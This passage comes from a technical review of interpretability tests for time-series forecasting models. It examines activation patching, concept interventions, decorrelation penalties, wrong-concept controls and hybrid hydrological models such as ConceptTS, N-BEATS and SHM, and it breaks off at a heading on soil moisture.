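The same experiment in the 2024 preprint gave a less uniform result. Patching the feed-forward bottleneck improved the forecasts at every delay, but patching the attention bottleneck made them worse at small delays. The 2026 manuscript plots results for both bottlenecks but discusses only the feed-forward one.

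The attention bottleneck failed, doing worse than the other version when someone changed its hour-of-day component, even though that component had the higher similarity score in the preprint (0.99 against 0.77). Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that attention heads represent time in a more complex way, so that changing one head has unforeseen consequences. The other two heads may also carry the time. After the patch, one head would then hold the true hour and two would hold the delayed one, a contradiction that never occurred in training. The model may well forecast better when all its heads encode the same hour, even one that is an hour behind, than when they encode different hours. If the other heads do carry the time, the attention bottleneck fails exclusivity.

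### Why a backwards clock would also pass

The toy forecaster from the first section shows how much a successful patch can prove. With the clock six hours slow, it forecast 1 − w for 6 a.m., where w is the weight on the clock. The correct value is 1.

| Weight w on the clock | Forecast, slow clock | Forecast after the patch | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No error to remove |
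| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | All |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | All |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | All |

The patch removes the whole error for every weight except zero, including w = −1, where a slow clock pushes the forecast the wrong way. It has to, because only one component changed and the patch restores its original value. Recovery is therefore evidence that the forecast depends on the component, but it can't establish what the component means.

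Training makes a backwards clock unlikely in the Amsterdam model, but checking the delayed run's forecasts from before the patch could rule it out. If the model uses the component as a clock, setting the timestamps back by six hours should make the forecast's daily peak arrive up to six hours late. Van Sprang and colleagues needed these forecasts to compute the errors, so the check would take no new runs.

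The experiment is better evidence for exclusivity, at least within the bottleneck. The AR and free components still received delayed timestamps, so the error should have stayed high if either had passed a strong clock signal to the decoder. This makes it unlikely that the free component acts as a second clock.

A patch can almost recover the original error even if some of the hour's effect goes through the free component, because MSE squares the remaining disturbance. Suppose 90% of the effect goes through the named component and 10% through the free one. After the patch, a tenth of the disturbance remains, which adds only a hundredth as much squared error. If a delay had added 0.5 to the MSE, the patched model would end up only about 0.005 above its original error, a difference too small to see on a plot whose axis runs to 1.0.

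The experiment compares three components of one layer, which is not enough to support the conclusion about other encoder layers. It also doesn't show whether the model infers the time of day from the electricity measurements, which were the same in both runs.

### The rest of the calendar

Each delayed timestamp gives the date as well as the hour, so a delay of 12 hours puts half of the time steps on the wrong date. The patch restores everything in the hour-of-day component that depends on the timestamps, including any information about the date.

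The near-complete recovery strengthens this concern, because the other two components kept the wrong dates. Either the dates that enter the encoder hardly affect the forecast, or the component called "hour of day" carries their effect. The component's similarity of 0.00 to the day of week isn't enough to tell which is true.

A delay of exactly 24 hours would distinguish the two explanations, but the longest delay in the experiment was 23 hours. A 24-hour delay makes every date wrong while keeping every hour correct. If the forecast gets worse and patching the hour-of-day component repairs it, the component carries the date. A complementary test would delay only the hour and not the other three calendar features.

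### Which timestamps the decoder received

The experiment's formulas delay only the input window's timestamps. Neither version of the paper states what happened to the future timestamps, which bypass the bottleneck.

If the future timestamps stayed correct, which is the natural reading of the formulas, the decoder had the true time in every run. The errors then measure how much the forecast worsens when the encoder and decoder have different times, and the patch removes that mismatch. The result would still show that the encoder's clock matters, but not how much information about the hour reaches the forecast through the decoder's own timestamps. If van Sprang and colleagues delayed the future timestamps too, the result is much stronger, because the forecast recovered while the decoder's clock was still wrong.

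Anyone with the trained model could test whether the hour affects the forecast only through its component by delaying just the future timestamps. If the forecast's daily pattern shifts, the hour can affect the forecast without going through its component, and the claim of exclusivity holds at most for the encoder.

### Missing controls

Van Sprang and colleagues patched only the hour-of-day component, the one they expected to work. If it is the only one that carries the time of day, patching the AR component or the free component instead should recover nothing. Patching all three must restore the encoder's original output exactly, because everything passes through them. These runs would show how the recovery divides among the components and could explain the odd behavior of the attention heads.

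Another control could test whether the component carries only the hour. The patched values came from the same electricity window as the run they went into, so they restored anything in the component that depends jointly on the time and the measurements. An analyst could instead use values from the same hour in a different week. If the forecast changes noticeably, the component holds something besides the hour that the decoder uses.

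Repeating the experiment on a model with the same three slices but trained without the similarity term (α = 0) would also help. If patching one slice of that model recovered the forecast equally well, the similarity term would not be the reason that information about the hour is concentrated in one slice.

The evidence also covers only one dataset and one of the two named concepts. The abstract of the 2026 manuscript describes the patching as evidence that the "components represent the predefined concepts", but nobody patched the AR component. A suitable test would swap the AR components of two windows that start at the same hour but have different AR forecasts, then check whether the model's forecast for each window moves toward the other window's AR forecast.

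The patching experiment is more useful as a test than as a way to correct data whose timestamps have shifted. Van Sprang and colleagues also present the patch as a practical remedy for such data because it avoids retraining, but it requires a run on the correct timestamps, and anyone who has those can give them to the model directly.

### Patching part of a component, and steering

The Amsterdam patch replaces a whole component. Analysts who don't know in advance where a network represents a concept often search for a single direction in its internal values and patch only along that direction. This can change the output through a mechanism the model never otherwise uses.

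Suppose a component has two numbers, a and b. The decoder ignores a, which follows the hour. It adds 2b to the forecast, but b is 0 on every real input, so the component has no influence on any real forecast. An analyst then takes a run with (a, b) = (1, 0) and patches it into a run with (0, 0), but only along the diagonal on which a and b change equally. The component becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the forecast rises by 1. A larger difference in the hour gives a larger rise, so the diagonal seems to carry the hour information that the decoder uses. Copying the whole component instead gives (1, 0), and the forecast stays the same.

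Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in language models in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Wu and colleagues objected in a 2024 reply that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under the same definition. Copying a whole component from a real run avoids the problem in the example whichever side is right, because b takes only values that the model produces.

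Steering is more exposed to this problem. Researchers steer a forecaster by adding a direction to its internal values, usually the difference between its typical values for two kinds of series. The probes in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* separated constant series from sinusoidal ones, and the paper also reports that steering can introduce a trend or periodicity into signals that lacked them.

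Intervening on a "periodicity" direction tests whether its label fits, since the intervention should produce a cycle and not, say, a jump. The result shows what the direction can do when altered, but the model may forecast ordinary seasonal series without using it. Removing the direction while the model forecasts a seasonal series would help check this. If the forecast still contains the cycle, the model didn't need the direction to produce it.

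### ConceptTS and its weather concepts

A concept intervention is easier to carry out if the designers give each concept a single number. *ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) does this for air pollution in Beijing. Its model forecasts the concentration of fine particles (PM2.5) for the next 96 hours from the previous 96. In the main setting, the model also receives the weather and the levels of five other pollutants for the forecast hours.

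Jiang and colleagues used a language model to generate the concepts from a description of the task, summary statistics and profiles of typical periods. The model returned names such as "is_calm_block", each with a short definition and a line of Python code that tests whether the concept applies to a given stretch of data. The code labelled the training data without human annotation. Some concepts describe the past 96 hours, others describe the whole forecast period, and the rest apply separately to each short block within it.

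For each concept, the network estimates a probability p and passes on a vector

c = p · e⁺ + (1 − p) · e⁻,

where e⁺ and e⁻ stand for "present" and "absent". Training sets these two vectors, and afterwards they are the same for every input. Only p varies, which closes one of the gaps in ordinary concept embedding models.

The decimals of p can still carry extra information, and the model has many such probabilities. The version that Jiang and colleagues used for their interventions had up to 20 concepts for the past, 30 for each of 16 blocks and 20 for the whole period, or up to 520 probabilities for a forecast of 96 numbers.

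The decoder also has a residual channel of only four numbers, which lets continuous information bypass the concepts. The training loss includes a penalty on the channel's size.

At the main test station, ConceptTS had an MAE of 12.71 micrograms per cubic metre, close to the best conventional model (12.34). On an electricity dataset, it did worse than all seven models it was compared with. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the data and a lack of concepts representing long cycles.

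### Inverting every label

To test whether the decoder relies on the concepts, Jiang and colleagues overwrote every probability at once, apparently in a model without the residual channel.

| Value written in for each concept | MAE |
|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 15.371 |
| The true label (0 or 1) | 23.331 |
| A random 0 or 1 | 60.818 |
| The opposite of the true label | 99.661 |

The jump from 15.371 to 99.661 is clear evidence that the decoder uses the probabilities. If it did not, inverting them would have changed nothing.

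A larger forecast error after inverting the concept labels isn't evidence that each concept affects the forecast as its name suggests. Suppose calm air and humid air always occur together, and the concentration is 20 without them and 80 with them. One decoder adds 30 for "calm" and 30 for "humid". Another adds 100 for "calm" and subtracts 40 for "humid". Both forecast perfectly, and inverting both labels produces an error of 60 in each. But in the second decoder, "humid" lowers the forecast when it should raise it.

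The size of the jump in error is also hard to interpret, because inverted labels can describe impossible conditions. The longest published list of block concepts includes all four seasons, so inverting those labels in January describes a block as being in spring, summer and autumn at once. Some of the error surely comes from such combinations, the spoofing that Li and Janson warn about.

### Changing one concept, or one group

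To test whether a concept matches its name, an analyst has to change it separately from the others. Jiang and colleagues moved the probability of "is_calm_block" from 0 to 1 and held the other concepts fixed. The forecast rose in both windows they show, one with clean air (about 12 micrograms) and one with heavy pollution (about 332). This is the expected direction, since calm air lets particles accumulate.

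This is better evidence for a name than the inverted labels, but it covers only one concept in two windows and tests only the direction of the change. The instructions to the language model already list the expected causes of pollution, including low wind, high pressure and high humidity, along with the fact that rain washes particles out. Jiang and colleagues could easily extend the test by varying every related concept across the whole test set and counting how often the forecast moves in the expected direction.

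They also blocked the three groups of concepts in turn, replacing each probability with its average over the test set.

| Group blocked | MAE |
|---|---|
| None | 15.042 |
| Concepts for the past 96 hours | 15.079 |
| Concepts for the whole forecast period | 16.454 |
| Concepts for each block | 58.236 |

Nearly all the accuracy depends on the block concepts, which undercuts one of the paper's examples. For a cold week in February, Jiang and colleagues point to a strongly active concept, "is_history_wind_anticorrelated", as a learned relationship that black-box models can't reveal. The pattern is in the data, so the label is accurate. But the concept belongs to the group for the past 96 hours, and blocking that group raises the error by 0.037, so on average the forecast hardly depends on it. A reader who takes the list of active concepts as the reasons for the forecast would be misled.

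The block concepts have a different problem, because they may refer to the future level of PM10, though not to PM2.5. PM10 includes all particles up to 10 micrometres, and therefore PM2.5, so "high PM10" can be a faithful reason for a high PM2.5 forecast but explain very little.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the error fell steadily as they added block concepts, which they take as confirmation that the model relies on combinations of concepts. With the residual channel off, the forecast can depend only on the concepts. But adding concepts also gives the model more numbers that can carry any kind of information. The error fell from 25.11 to 15.00 when they kept the same concepts but divided the forecast period into 32 blocks instead of 2. Finer timing is a legitimate reason for that improvement, but having sixteen times as many block probabilities could also help by carrying more unnamed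 information.

### Accuracy from one version, faithfulness from another

The penalty on the residual channel determines how much of the forecast goes through the concepts. Jiang and colleagues trained the model with three penalty weights and measured the error with and without the channel.

| Penalty weight | MAE, full model | MAE, concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
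| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The version in the first row, with the published error of 12.71, depends heavily on the channel. Without those four unnamed numbers its error rises to 33.07, although some of that gap may be spoofing, since the decoder had learned to expect the channel. The interventions used a version with an error of about 15.4, which resembles the one in the last row, so the evidence that the decoder relies on its concepts doesn't carry over to the more accurate model. ConceptTS can be nearly as accurate as the best conventional models, or it can forecast almost entirely from its concepts with about a fifth more error.

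### Supplying the true values

The second row of the intervention table may be the most useful. Replacing the probabilities with the true labels raised the error from 15.371 to 23.331, although correct information should help. Jiang and colleagues explain that the probabilities express degrees, such as "very cold" and "slightly cold", which a yes-or-no label discards. Whether this extra information counts as leakage depends on what the component's name covers. The degree of coldness is arguably part of the concept "cold", even though the line of code that defines the concept doesn't include it.

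Poorly learned concepts could also be responsible. The network is nearly perfect at recognising cold periods, but for "is_forecast_warming" it ranks a true case above a false one only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its probabilities for such a concept probably stay near the middle of the range, so a decoder trained on them would rarely have received values close to 0 or 1. Rounding the model's own probabilities to 0 or 1, as Skirzyński and colleagues did, would help separate the explanations. If rounding alone causes most of the damage to the forecast, the cause is the loss of intermediate values or the decoder's lack of training on extreme ones, rather than labels that contradict the network.

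The true labels also provide evidence in the model's favor. The error was about 58 with the block concepts blocked, about 15 with the model's own probabilities, and 23 with the true labels, though these figures come from two slightly different runs. Roughly four fifths of the improvement therefore remains when each concept is reduced to exactly what its definition says. This supports the names better than the inverted labels do, because it shows that the defined concepts are enough for most of the forecast.

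Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use true concept values as a general test of faithfulness. They argue that replacing a faithful model's predicted concept values with the true ones should improve its answers, and that worse answers are a sign of leakage. They compared four models that use 195 concepts to sort illustrated news articles into sports, music, food and technology. The scores in the table measure concept-task leakage.

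| Model | Leakage score | Effect of supplying true values |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a penalty on leakage | 0.005 | Accuracy keeps improving |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.027 | Improves, then slips slightly |
| Residual connection during training only | 0.377 | Accuracy falls |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.388 | Almost none |

The corrections helped the two models with little leakage but not the two with a lot, which fits the argument. But the leakiest model didn't get worse, and Moreau and colleagues attribute its flat result to poor concept predictions instead. Four models on one dataset aren't enough to separate the effect of leakage from that of poor concept predictions. The independent bottleneck's scores are also identical to its scores on another dataset, so they may have been copied by mistake. The "true" values are similarity scores from other pretrained networks, so an improvement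 partly reflects agreement with those networks.

ConceptTS is a forecasting example of the failure they describe. However, a drop in accuracy there doesn't prove leakage, because the true labels also differ in form from the probabilities the decoder learned to use. The test is most convincing when the true values have the same form and range as the predicted ones.

For an hour-of-day component, whose true value comes straight from the calendar, the test needs a deliberately wrong clock, as in the time-shift experiment.

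## Tests with known answers and with deliberately wrong concepts

On real electricity data, nobody knows exactly what the hour of day should contribute to a forecast, so testing whether a component matches its name involves some guesswork. Researchers can reduce this guesswork by building a series from known parts and checking whether each component captures the part it is supposed to represent. They can also train the same model on a shuffled, irrelevant or random concept and repeat the tests. If the wrong concept passes a test just as easily, that test provides no evidence that the component represents the right one.

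### Three sine waves

Van Sprang and colleagues built a series by adding three waves:

f₁(t) = sin(2πt)
f₂(t) = ½ sin(4πt + π/4)
f₃(t) = ¼ sin(6πt + π/2) + ε

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. They trained an Autoformer with an attention bottleneck of three heads and gave each head one wave as its concept. With α = 0.8, similarity had four times the weight of forecast error in the training loss.

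| Part of the encoder | CKA with wave 1 | CKA with wave 2 | CKA with wave 3 (noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, all three heads | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Bottleneck, head 1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Bottleneck, head 2 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Bottleneck, head 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Last layer, all three heads | 0.04 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.01 |

The 0.37 for wave 3 is close to the highest score a noise-free copy of the wave could get, because the concept here includes the noise. The wave has a variance of 0.031 and the noise has 0.04, so even a perfect copy of the wave without the noise would score only 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.04) ≈ 0.44. If head 3 ignores the noise, its score against the clean wave would be 0.37 / 0.44 ≈ 0.84. Nobody can predict the noise, so a forecaster has no use for it.

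Over five runs, the model had an MSE of 0.36 ± 0.17 and an MAE of 0.46 ± 0.12. Van Sprang and colleagues say that it forecasts well, which seems generous. A forecast with all three waves exactly right would have an MSE of 0.04, and one that always predicted zero would have an MSE of about 0.70, so the model is about halfway between the two. (If they rescaled the series to a variance of 1 before training, as is common, the two limits are 0.06 and 1.)

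The scores in the encoder's last layer, which feeds the decoder, are also odd. Wave 1 accounts for 72% of the series' variance, yet the heads in that layer barely resemble it. The forecast may not get wave 1 from head 1, because the decoder also receives the recent part of the series, which contains all three waves.

This is easy to check because the parts are known. Removing one wave from a perfect forecast raises the MSE by that wave's variance, which is 0.5 for wave 1, 0.125 for wave 2 and 0.031 for wave 3. Blanking head 1 should remove the slowest wave from the forecast and leave the other two unchanged. Van Sprang and colleagues ran their patching experiment only on the electricity data, so the synthetic test is evidence about content but not about use or meaning.

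They also found that forecasts got slightly worse with lower values of α, and suggested that well-chosen concepts improve a model when the true parts are known. That may be right, but the difference is small and the errors vary a lot between runs. A heavy similarity term might also help for another reason, such as keeping the heads from fitting noise. A good control would be to use three waves with frequencies that don't occur in the series as the concepts. If a higher α improved those forecasts too, the improvement wouldn't depend on choosing the right concepts.

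The test was also easy in other ways. The training loss included the waves as targets, so the network didn't have to discover them, and the list of concepts was complete. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over full cycles, so each head's target was distinct from the others. By contrast, the AR forecast and the hour of day both follow the daily rhythm, and a network can divide that rhythm between the two components in many ways.

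### Trend and seasonality by construction

Some forecasters avoid training targets altogether and restrict the shapes a component can produce. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, describe a well-known example. Their network consists of blocks, each of which produces a partial forecast ŷ and a "backcast" x̂, its estimate of what it has accounted for in the input window. The next block receives the input with the backcast subtracted, and the final forecast is the sum of all the partial ones:

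x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} − x̂_{ℓ−1}  and  ŷ = Σ ŷ_ℓ.

In the interpretable version, three trend blocks come first and three seasonality blocks follow. With t running from 0 to just under 1 over the horizon, their outputs are

trend: θ₀ + θ₁t + … + θ_p t^p, with p around 2 or 3
seasonality: Σ [aᵢ cos(2πit) + bᵢ sin(2πit)].

The network sets only the coefficients. The forecast is a plain sum, so the trend blocks' entire output enters it at full weight. The forecast therefore has to use the trend component, whereas the decoder in the Amsterdam model can ignore a component.

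The restricted shapes guarantee less about meaning than they seem to. Both formulas include a constant, so the overall level of the forecast can belong to either part. If the horizon covers exactly one cycle of a sine wave, a cubic "trend" can reproduce 99% of the wave's variance. (A quadratic can manage only 61%.)

The seasonality formula is even more flexible. For monthly series the horizon is 18 steps, and the formula provides 17 independent patterns, enough to produce almost any sequence of 18 numbers. Its waves have periods of 18 months, 9 months, 6 months and so on, so none has a period of 12 months. The formula can also reproduce 99% of the variance of a straight line, so it doesn't by itself keep the trend out of "seasonality". The separation has to come from training, and it helps that the trend blocks get the input first.

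Oreshkin and colleagues plotted the trend and seasonality outputs for six series, one for each sampling frequency from yearly to hourly. The trend outputs were slow and monotonic, and the seasonality outputs were regular cycles. As a control, they also plotted a generic version of the network that learns its own shapes and has no named parts. Each of its two halves contained trend, seasonality or both. The comparison is good evidence that the restrictions help separate trend from seasonality, but six plots judged by eye can't show how often the separation fails. Tests on series with a known trend and cycle would allow a proper count of the failures.

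The generic version was also about as accurate as the interpretable one. On the 100,000 series of the M4 forecasting competition, their errors were 0.797 and 0.798 respectively, on a scale where a simple seasonal forecast scores 1. The restrictions barely affected accuracy there, but that accuracy can't be evidence for the names, since a network without names matched it.

### How two parts can trade a pattern

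Suppose a forecaster adds a "daily" part that repeats every day to a "weekly" part that repeats every seven days. Any pattern that repeats every day also repeats every seven days, so the weekly part can represent it too. The table gives three ways to make the same weekday forecast.

| | 00:00 | 06:00 | 12:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 40 | 55 | 60 | 45 |
| Split A: daily part | −10 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
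| Split A: weekly part | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split B: daily part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split B: weekly part | 40 | 55 | 60 | 45 |
| Split C: daily part | 10 | −5 | −10 | 5 |
| Split C: weekly part | 30 | 60 | 70 | 40 |

We can't tell these models apart by their errors, however much test data we have. In split C, a plot of the daily part would suggest that demand peaks at midnight, although the forecast peaks at noon. Blanking the daily part can't distinguish A from C either, just as it couldn't reveal the backwards clock in the toy forecaster.

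An intervention can distinguish A, B and C. Changing only the daily part's clock from midnight to noon raises the forecast by 20 in A, does not change it in B and lowers it by 20 in C. All three plots accurately show what the model computes, but the daily part has the effect its name implies only in A.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, produced this problem in NeuralProphet, a forecaster that adds up parts such as trend and seasonality. Statisticians call it concurvity, meaning that some combination of the parts' outputs can cancel to a constant. They kept only a daily and a weekly part, each a sum of waves. The weekly part's waves have periods of 7 days, 3.5 days and so on, and the seventh has a period of one day, so it can stand in for the daily cycle. By default, NeuralProphet gives the weekly part only three waves, which prevents this overlap, but the default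 model fitted their artificial series poorly. With 400 waves in each part the fit was nearly exact, but the parts contained large, fast oscillations that cancelled each other out.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to the average absolute correlation between pairs of parts:

R = average over pairs i < j of |Corr(fᵢ, fⱼ)|.

Averaged over ten random starts, a stronger penalty sharply reduced the correlation between the daily and weekly parts and raised the error only slightly. The forecasting evidence comes only from this artificial series, but the mechanism is general. It would also penalize split C, where the two parts move in opposite directions.

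The penalty wouldn't necessarily favour A over B. It allows the weekly part to hold the whole pattern, as long as what remains in the daily part is uncorrelated with the weekly part. Siems and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a toy example with two identical inputs, only one of which generated the target. The model used both inputs without the penalty and only one with it, but showed no preference for the true one. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9 instead, the model chose the true one more often.

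In a harder test with a known answer, three of seven closely related inputs determined the target directly. An unpenalised model ranked two of the wrong inputs above one of the right ones. Adding a penalty on correlation between the model's parts moved the three right inputs to the top, but reduced the share of variance explained from 80.8% to 79.3%. A conventional penalty on the size of the parts also found all three, although it left the parts about as correlated as before. The decorrelation penalty is therefore useful, but a model can identify the right inputs without making its parts less correlated. The decorrelation penalty could also do harm if the true contributions are correlated, as those of temperature and the hour probably are.

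Siems and colleagues also trained models of Californian house prices from 60 random starts. Without the penalty, the apparent importance of correlated inputs varied much more between runs. Retraining is an easy check for forecasting models too. If the "daily" part looks different after every run while the error stays the same, its shape depends partly on the random start.

*BASTION* (2026) presents a statistical method for separating trend from seasonality and gives conditions under which only one split is possible. The method penalises changes in the trend's slope and departures from a seasonal pattern. The paper proves that two splits can fit equally well only if they differ by a pattern that none of the penalties affects. With one seasonal part, the split is either unique or unique up to a constant, depending on the seasonal penalty. With several seasonal parts, the split is no longer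 unique. In the daily and weekly example, a penalty that allows any weekly repetition also allows any daily one, so a daily pattern can be assigned to either part.

Adding named parts can therefore make each name less certain. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) extends N-BEATS with a part for outside inputs. In its example, the forecast of Nordic electricity prices is the sum of a level, a trend, a seasonality and the effect of electricity load. Without the load part, the forecast in that example has a strong negative bias, so the extra part seems to help. But load also has a daily rhythm, which could shift between the seasonal part and the load part in the same way.

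### Random concepts and wrong labels in image models

The most thorough test with wrong concepts so far comes from image classifiers. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that random projections gave good accuracy despite having no meaning, and compared them with real concept sets of the same size. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the named concepts did only marginally better.

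They then looked for a measure that would reveal badly learned concepts even when accuracy was good, using Elements, a set of artificial images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They froze a trained network, learned the concepts in different ways and trained a final classifier to name the object from them. They also replaced this classifier with a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the right class and, unlike the trained classifier, can't adapt to badly learned concepts.

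| How the model learned its concepts | Accuracy of the concepts | Accuracy with a trained classifier | Accuracy with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
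| Labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The bottom three rows use labels from pretrained vision models. Random guessing among the 36 classes would be right about 3% of the time, so the last model's concepts are almost useless to anyone who takes their names literally. Yet every model looks nearly perfect with a trained classifier.

The second row is a case of shifted data. The model learned "striped" and similar concepts from abstract patterns, where it recognised them 98% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 77% on the objects in the task. To predict such failures without concept labels for the task, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the two sets of images by the network's internal values. If its error rate is ε, the distance between the sets is roughly

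d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε),

which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. Across pairs of four image sets, this distance had a correlation of over 0.9 with the actual concept errors. A forecasting team could do the same with a "calm air" concept learned in summer and used in winter.

Wrong labels are a separate problem, and how they are wrong matters more than how many there are. If c̃ is the label the model learns from, c* the true one and f(x) the network's internal values, the errors distort a concept in proportion to

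E[(c̃ − c*) ⊗ f(x)],

the average product of the label error and each internal value. Random errors mostly average out, which is why 25% of them did almost no harm. Systematic errors don't, as when a vision model labels every stretch of water "boat". For an hour-of-day concept, occasional misprints in the timestamps would be harmless, but a clock that ignored daylight saving time would teach the wrong hour all summer.

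Some of the proposed measures are less convincing than the fixed rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking label sources by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's internal values, where lower is better. Grounding DINO ranks best at 0.142, ahead of CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155, but its concepts did by far the worst with the fixed rule. The researchers also compare the direction of each learned concept inside the network with the true direction, where 1 is a perfect match. The model with 25% random errors had nearly perfect concepts but scored 0.02, no better than the Grounding DINO model.

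Even the concept accuracy is misleading for Grounding DINO. Each image has only a few of the concepts, so a model that nearly always predicts "absent" is right most of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that Grounding DINO was poor at detecting concepts that were present.

All of this evidence comes from image models that add concepts to an already trained network. The argument about random projections doesn't depend on images, but we don't yet know how much a forecaster can recover from a few random components. The fixed rule is easy to apply to forecasting. For an hour-of-day component, an analyst could read the hour from the component with a rule fixed in advance, look up the typical load for that hour and check how accurate the resulting forecast is.

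### The same experiment for a forecaster

Neither version of the Amsterdam study includes a model trained on wrong concepts. The closest it comes is the run with α = 0, which has no concepts at all. A fuller control would keep the Autoformer, the data, the three components and α = 0.3, and change only the concepts. At least three replacements seem worth trying:

- *A shuffled hour.* Each training window gets the hours of another window, chosen at random. The concept still has a 24-hour shape but no longer matches the data.
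- *The day of the month.* The timestamps contain it, so the network can copy it as easily as the hour, but it probably has little to do with electricity use.
- *An AR model with random weights.* It is still a linear combination of past values, but it doesn't forecast anything.

The shuffled hour isn't a fair control on its own, because the network can't work it out from the input, so a poor result might only mean that the concept was impossible to learn. The day of the month avoids this problem. The experimenter would then repeat every test on the new models, including the similarity scores, the removal of each component and the time-shift experiment.

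| Test | What it would mean if the day-of-month model did as well |
|---|---|
| Similarity of component 2 to its own concept | A high score shows that the training term works, not that the concept suits the task. |
| Forecast error | The model doesn't need the hour as a concept to forecast well. |
| Blanking component 2 | The component matters to the forecast whatever its concept is. |
| Restoring component 2 after a time shift | Information about the hour passes through this component even without training it to resemble the hour. |

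The day-of-month model would probably match the original on similarity, because it only has to copy an input. It might well match on forecast error too, since the α = 0 model did and the free component could carry the hour instead. The right concept should matter most in the time-shift experiment, because restoring a component trained on the day of the month should repair much less of the damage.

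The AR control could cast the most doubt on a component's label. Random combinations of past values can preserve most of the information in those values, as random projections do for images. A decoder might forecast just as well from these combinations, and the original model's low error would then be weak evidence that its first component is correctly labeled "AR".

N-BEATS needs a slightly different control because the components of its generic version have no names. Replacing the waves in the seasonality blocks with 17 fixed random patterns would keep the blocks equally flexible but remove the waves' meaning. If accuracy stayed the same, the waves would affect only how the output looks to a reader.

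These experiments need little compute. Van Sprang and colleagues report about 30 minutes of training per model on a single older graphics card, so testing three wrong concepts with five runs each would take less than eight hours.

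## Comparing components with independent measurements

Some components are named after quantities that other people measure or estimate, such as soil moisture. An analyst can compare such a component with data that was not used to build the model. River-flow forecasting is a good test case because hydrologists have long built models from named stores of water, and some now attach neural networks to them.

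### A water model with a network at the controls

A conceptual hydrological model treats a catchment, the land that drains into a river, as a few connected stores of water. Rain and melted snow fill the stores, while evaporation and outflow empty them. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, use a model called SHM with five stores: snow, the unsaturated zone (the soil above the groundwater), fast flow, interflow and baseflow. Eight parameters control how water moves between them. For example, the water leaving the soil each day is

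q_out = q_in · (s / s_max)^β,

where q_in is the water entering the soil, s is the amount the soil already holds, and s_max and β are parameters. If the soil holds 80 mm out of a possible 100 mm and β = 2, 64% of the incoming water passes through. At 60 mm, only 36% does.

Hydrologists usually fit one fixed set of parameters to each catchment. In the hybrid version, a neural network sets new values for all eight parameters every day. The network is an LSTM, which keeps an internal memory and updates it at each time step. Its inputs are the weather and some fixed facts about the catchment. The water model then computes the river flow from these parameters. Training compares only this flow with measurements and uses no data on how wet the soil is, so the soil store's name comes only from its place in the equations.

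### Good forecasts from a nonsensical structure

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues used records from about 670 British catchments, training on 1980–1997 and testing on 1998–2008. They scored the forecasts with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − Σ(Q_obs − Q_sim)² / Σ(Q_obs − Q_mean)²,

which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average flow.

They then altered the water model. One version replaced all the stores with a single bucket. Another, called NonSense, removed the fast-flow store and sent water through the remaining stores in an implausible order. Rain entered the slow baseflow store first, then the interflow store, and finally the soil.

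| Water model | Median NSE, fixed parameters | Median NSE, network sets parameters daily |
|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (network alone) | – | 0.87 |

The single-bucket hybrid slightly outperformed the hybrid with the sensible structure, and even the NonSense hybrid beat the ordinary SHM in 60% of the catchments. Forecast accuracy therefore can't show that the named stores do what their names suggest. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against using accuracy to choose between water models in hybrids of this kind.

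The structure matters so little because the bucket's equation barely restricts the forecast, as long as the network can work out from the weather how full the bucket is. The outflow is Q = S/k, where S is the water in the bucket and the network can choose any k from 1 to 500. If the bucket holds 100 mm, the network can match a daily river flow of 2 mm with k = 50 or 5 mm with k = 20, and it can produce any flow from 0.2 to 100 mm.

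In the journal's public review, an anonymous referee asked for an even simpler starting point, Q = c · P, in which the network sets a coefficient c and multiplies it by the rainfall P, with complexity then added one step at a time. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues replied that this model would very likely match the performance of the network alone but would offer nothing to interpret. Their claim about performance seems wrong if P is the day's rainfall, because the model would forecast zero flow on every dry day, and rivers keep flowing between storms. The referee's sequence of models could have shown how much the hybrid's water model adds beyond a store that retains past rain.

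The referee also wanted more catchments. The preprint used only 60, chosen partly because they had little human influence. The researchers defended that choice in their reply, but the published article covers 669 catchments and reports much the same pattern in both sets.

The water model does restrict the forecast in one respect, because it can't create or destroy water. The SHM hybrid had an NSE below zero in 44 catchments, compared with 3 for the network alone. Thirty-seven of those 44 were also among the worst for the ordinary SHM, which suggests faulty input data. If the recorded rainfall is too low, a network on its own can learn to correct for it, but a hybrid that conserves mass can't supply the missing water.

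### Recovering soil moisture without training on it
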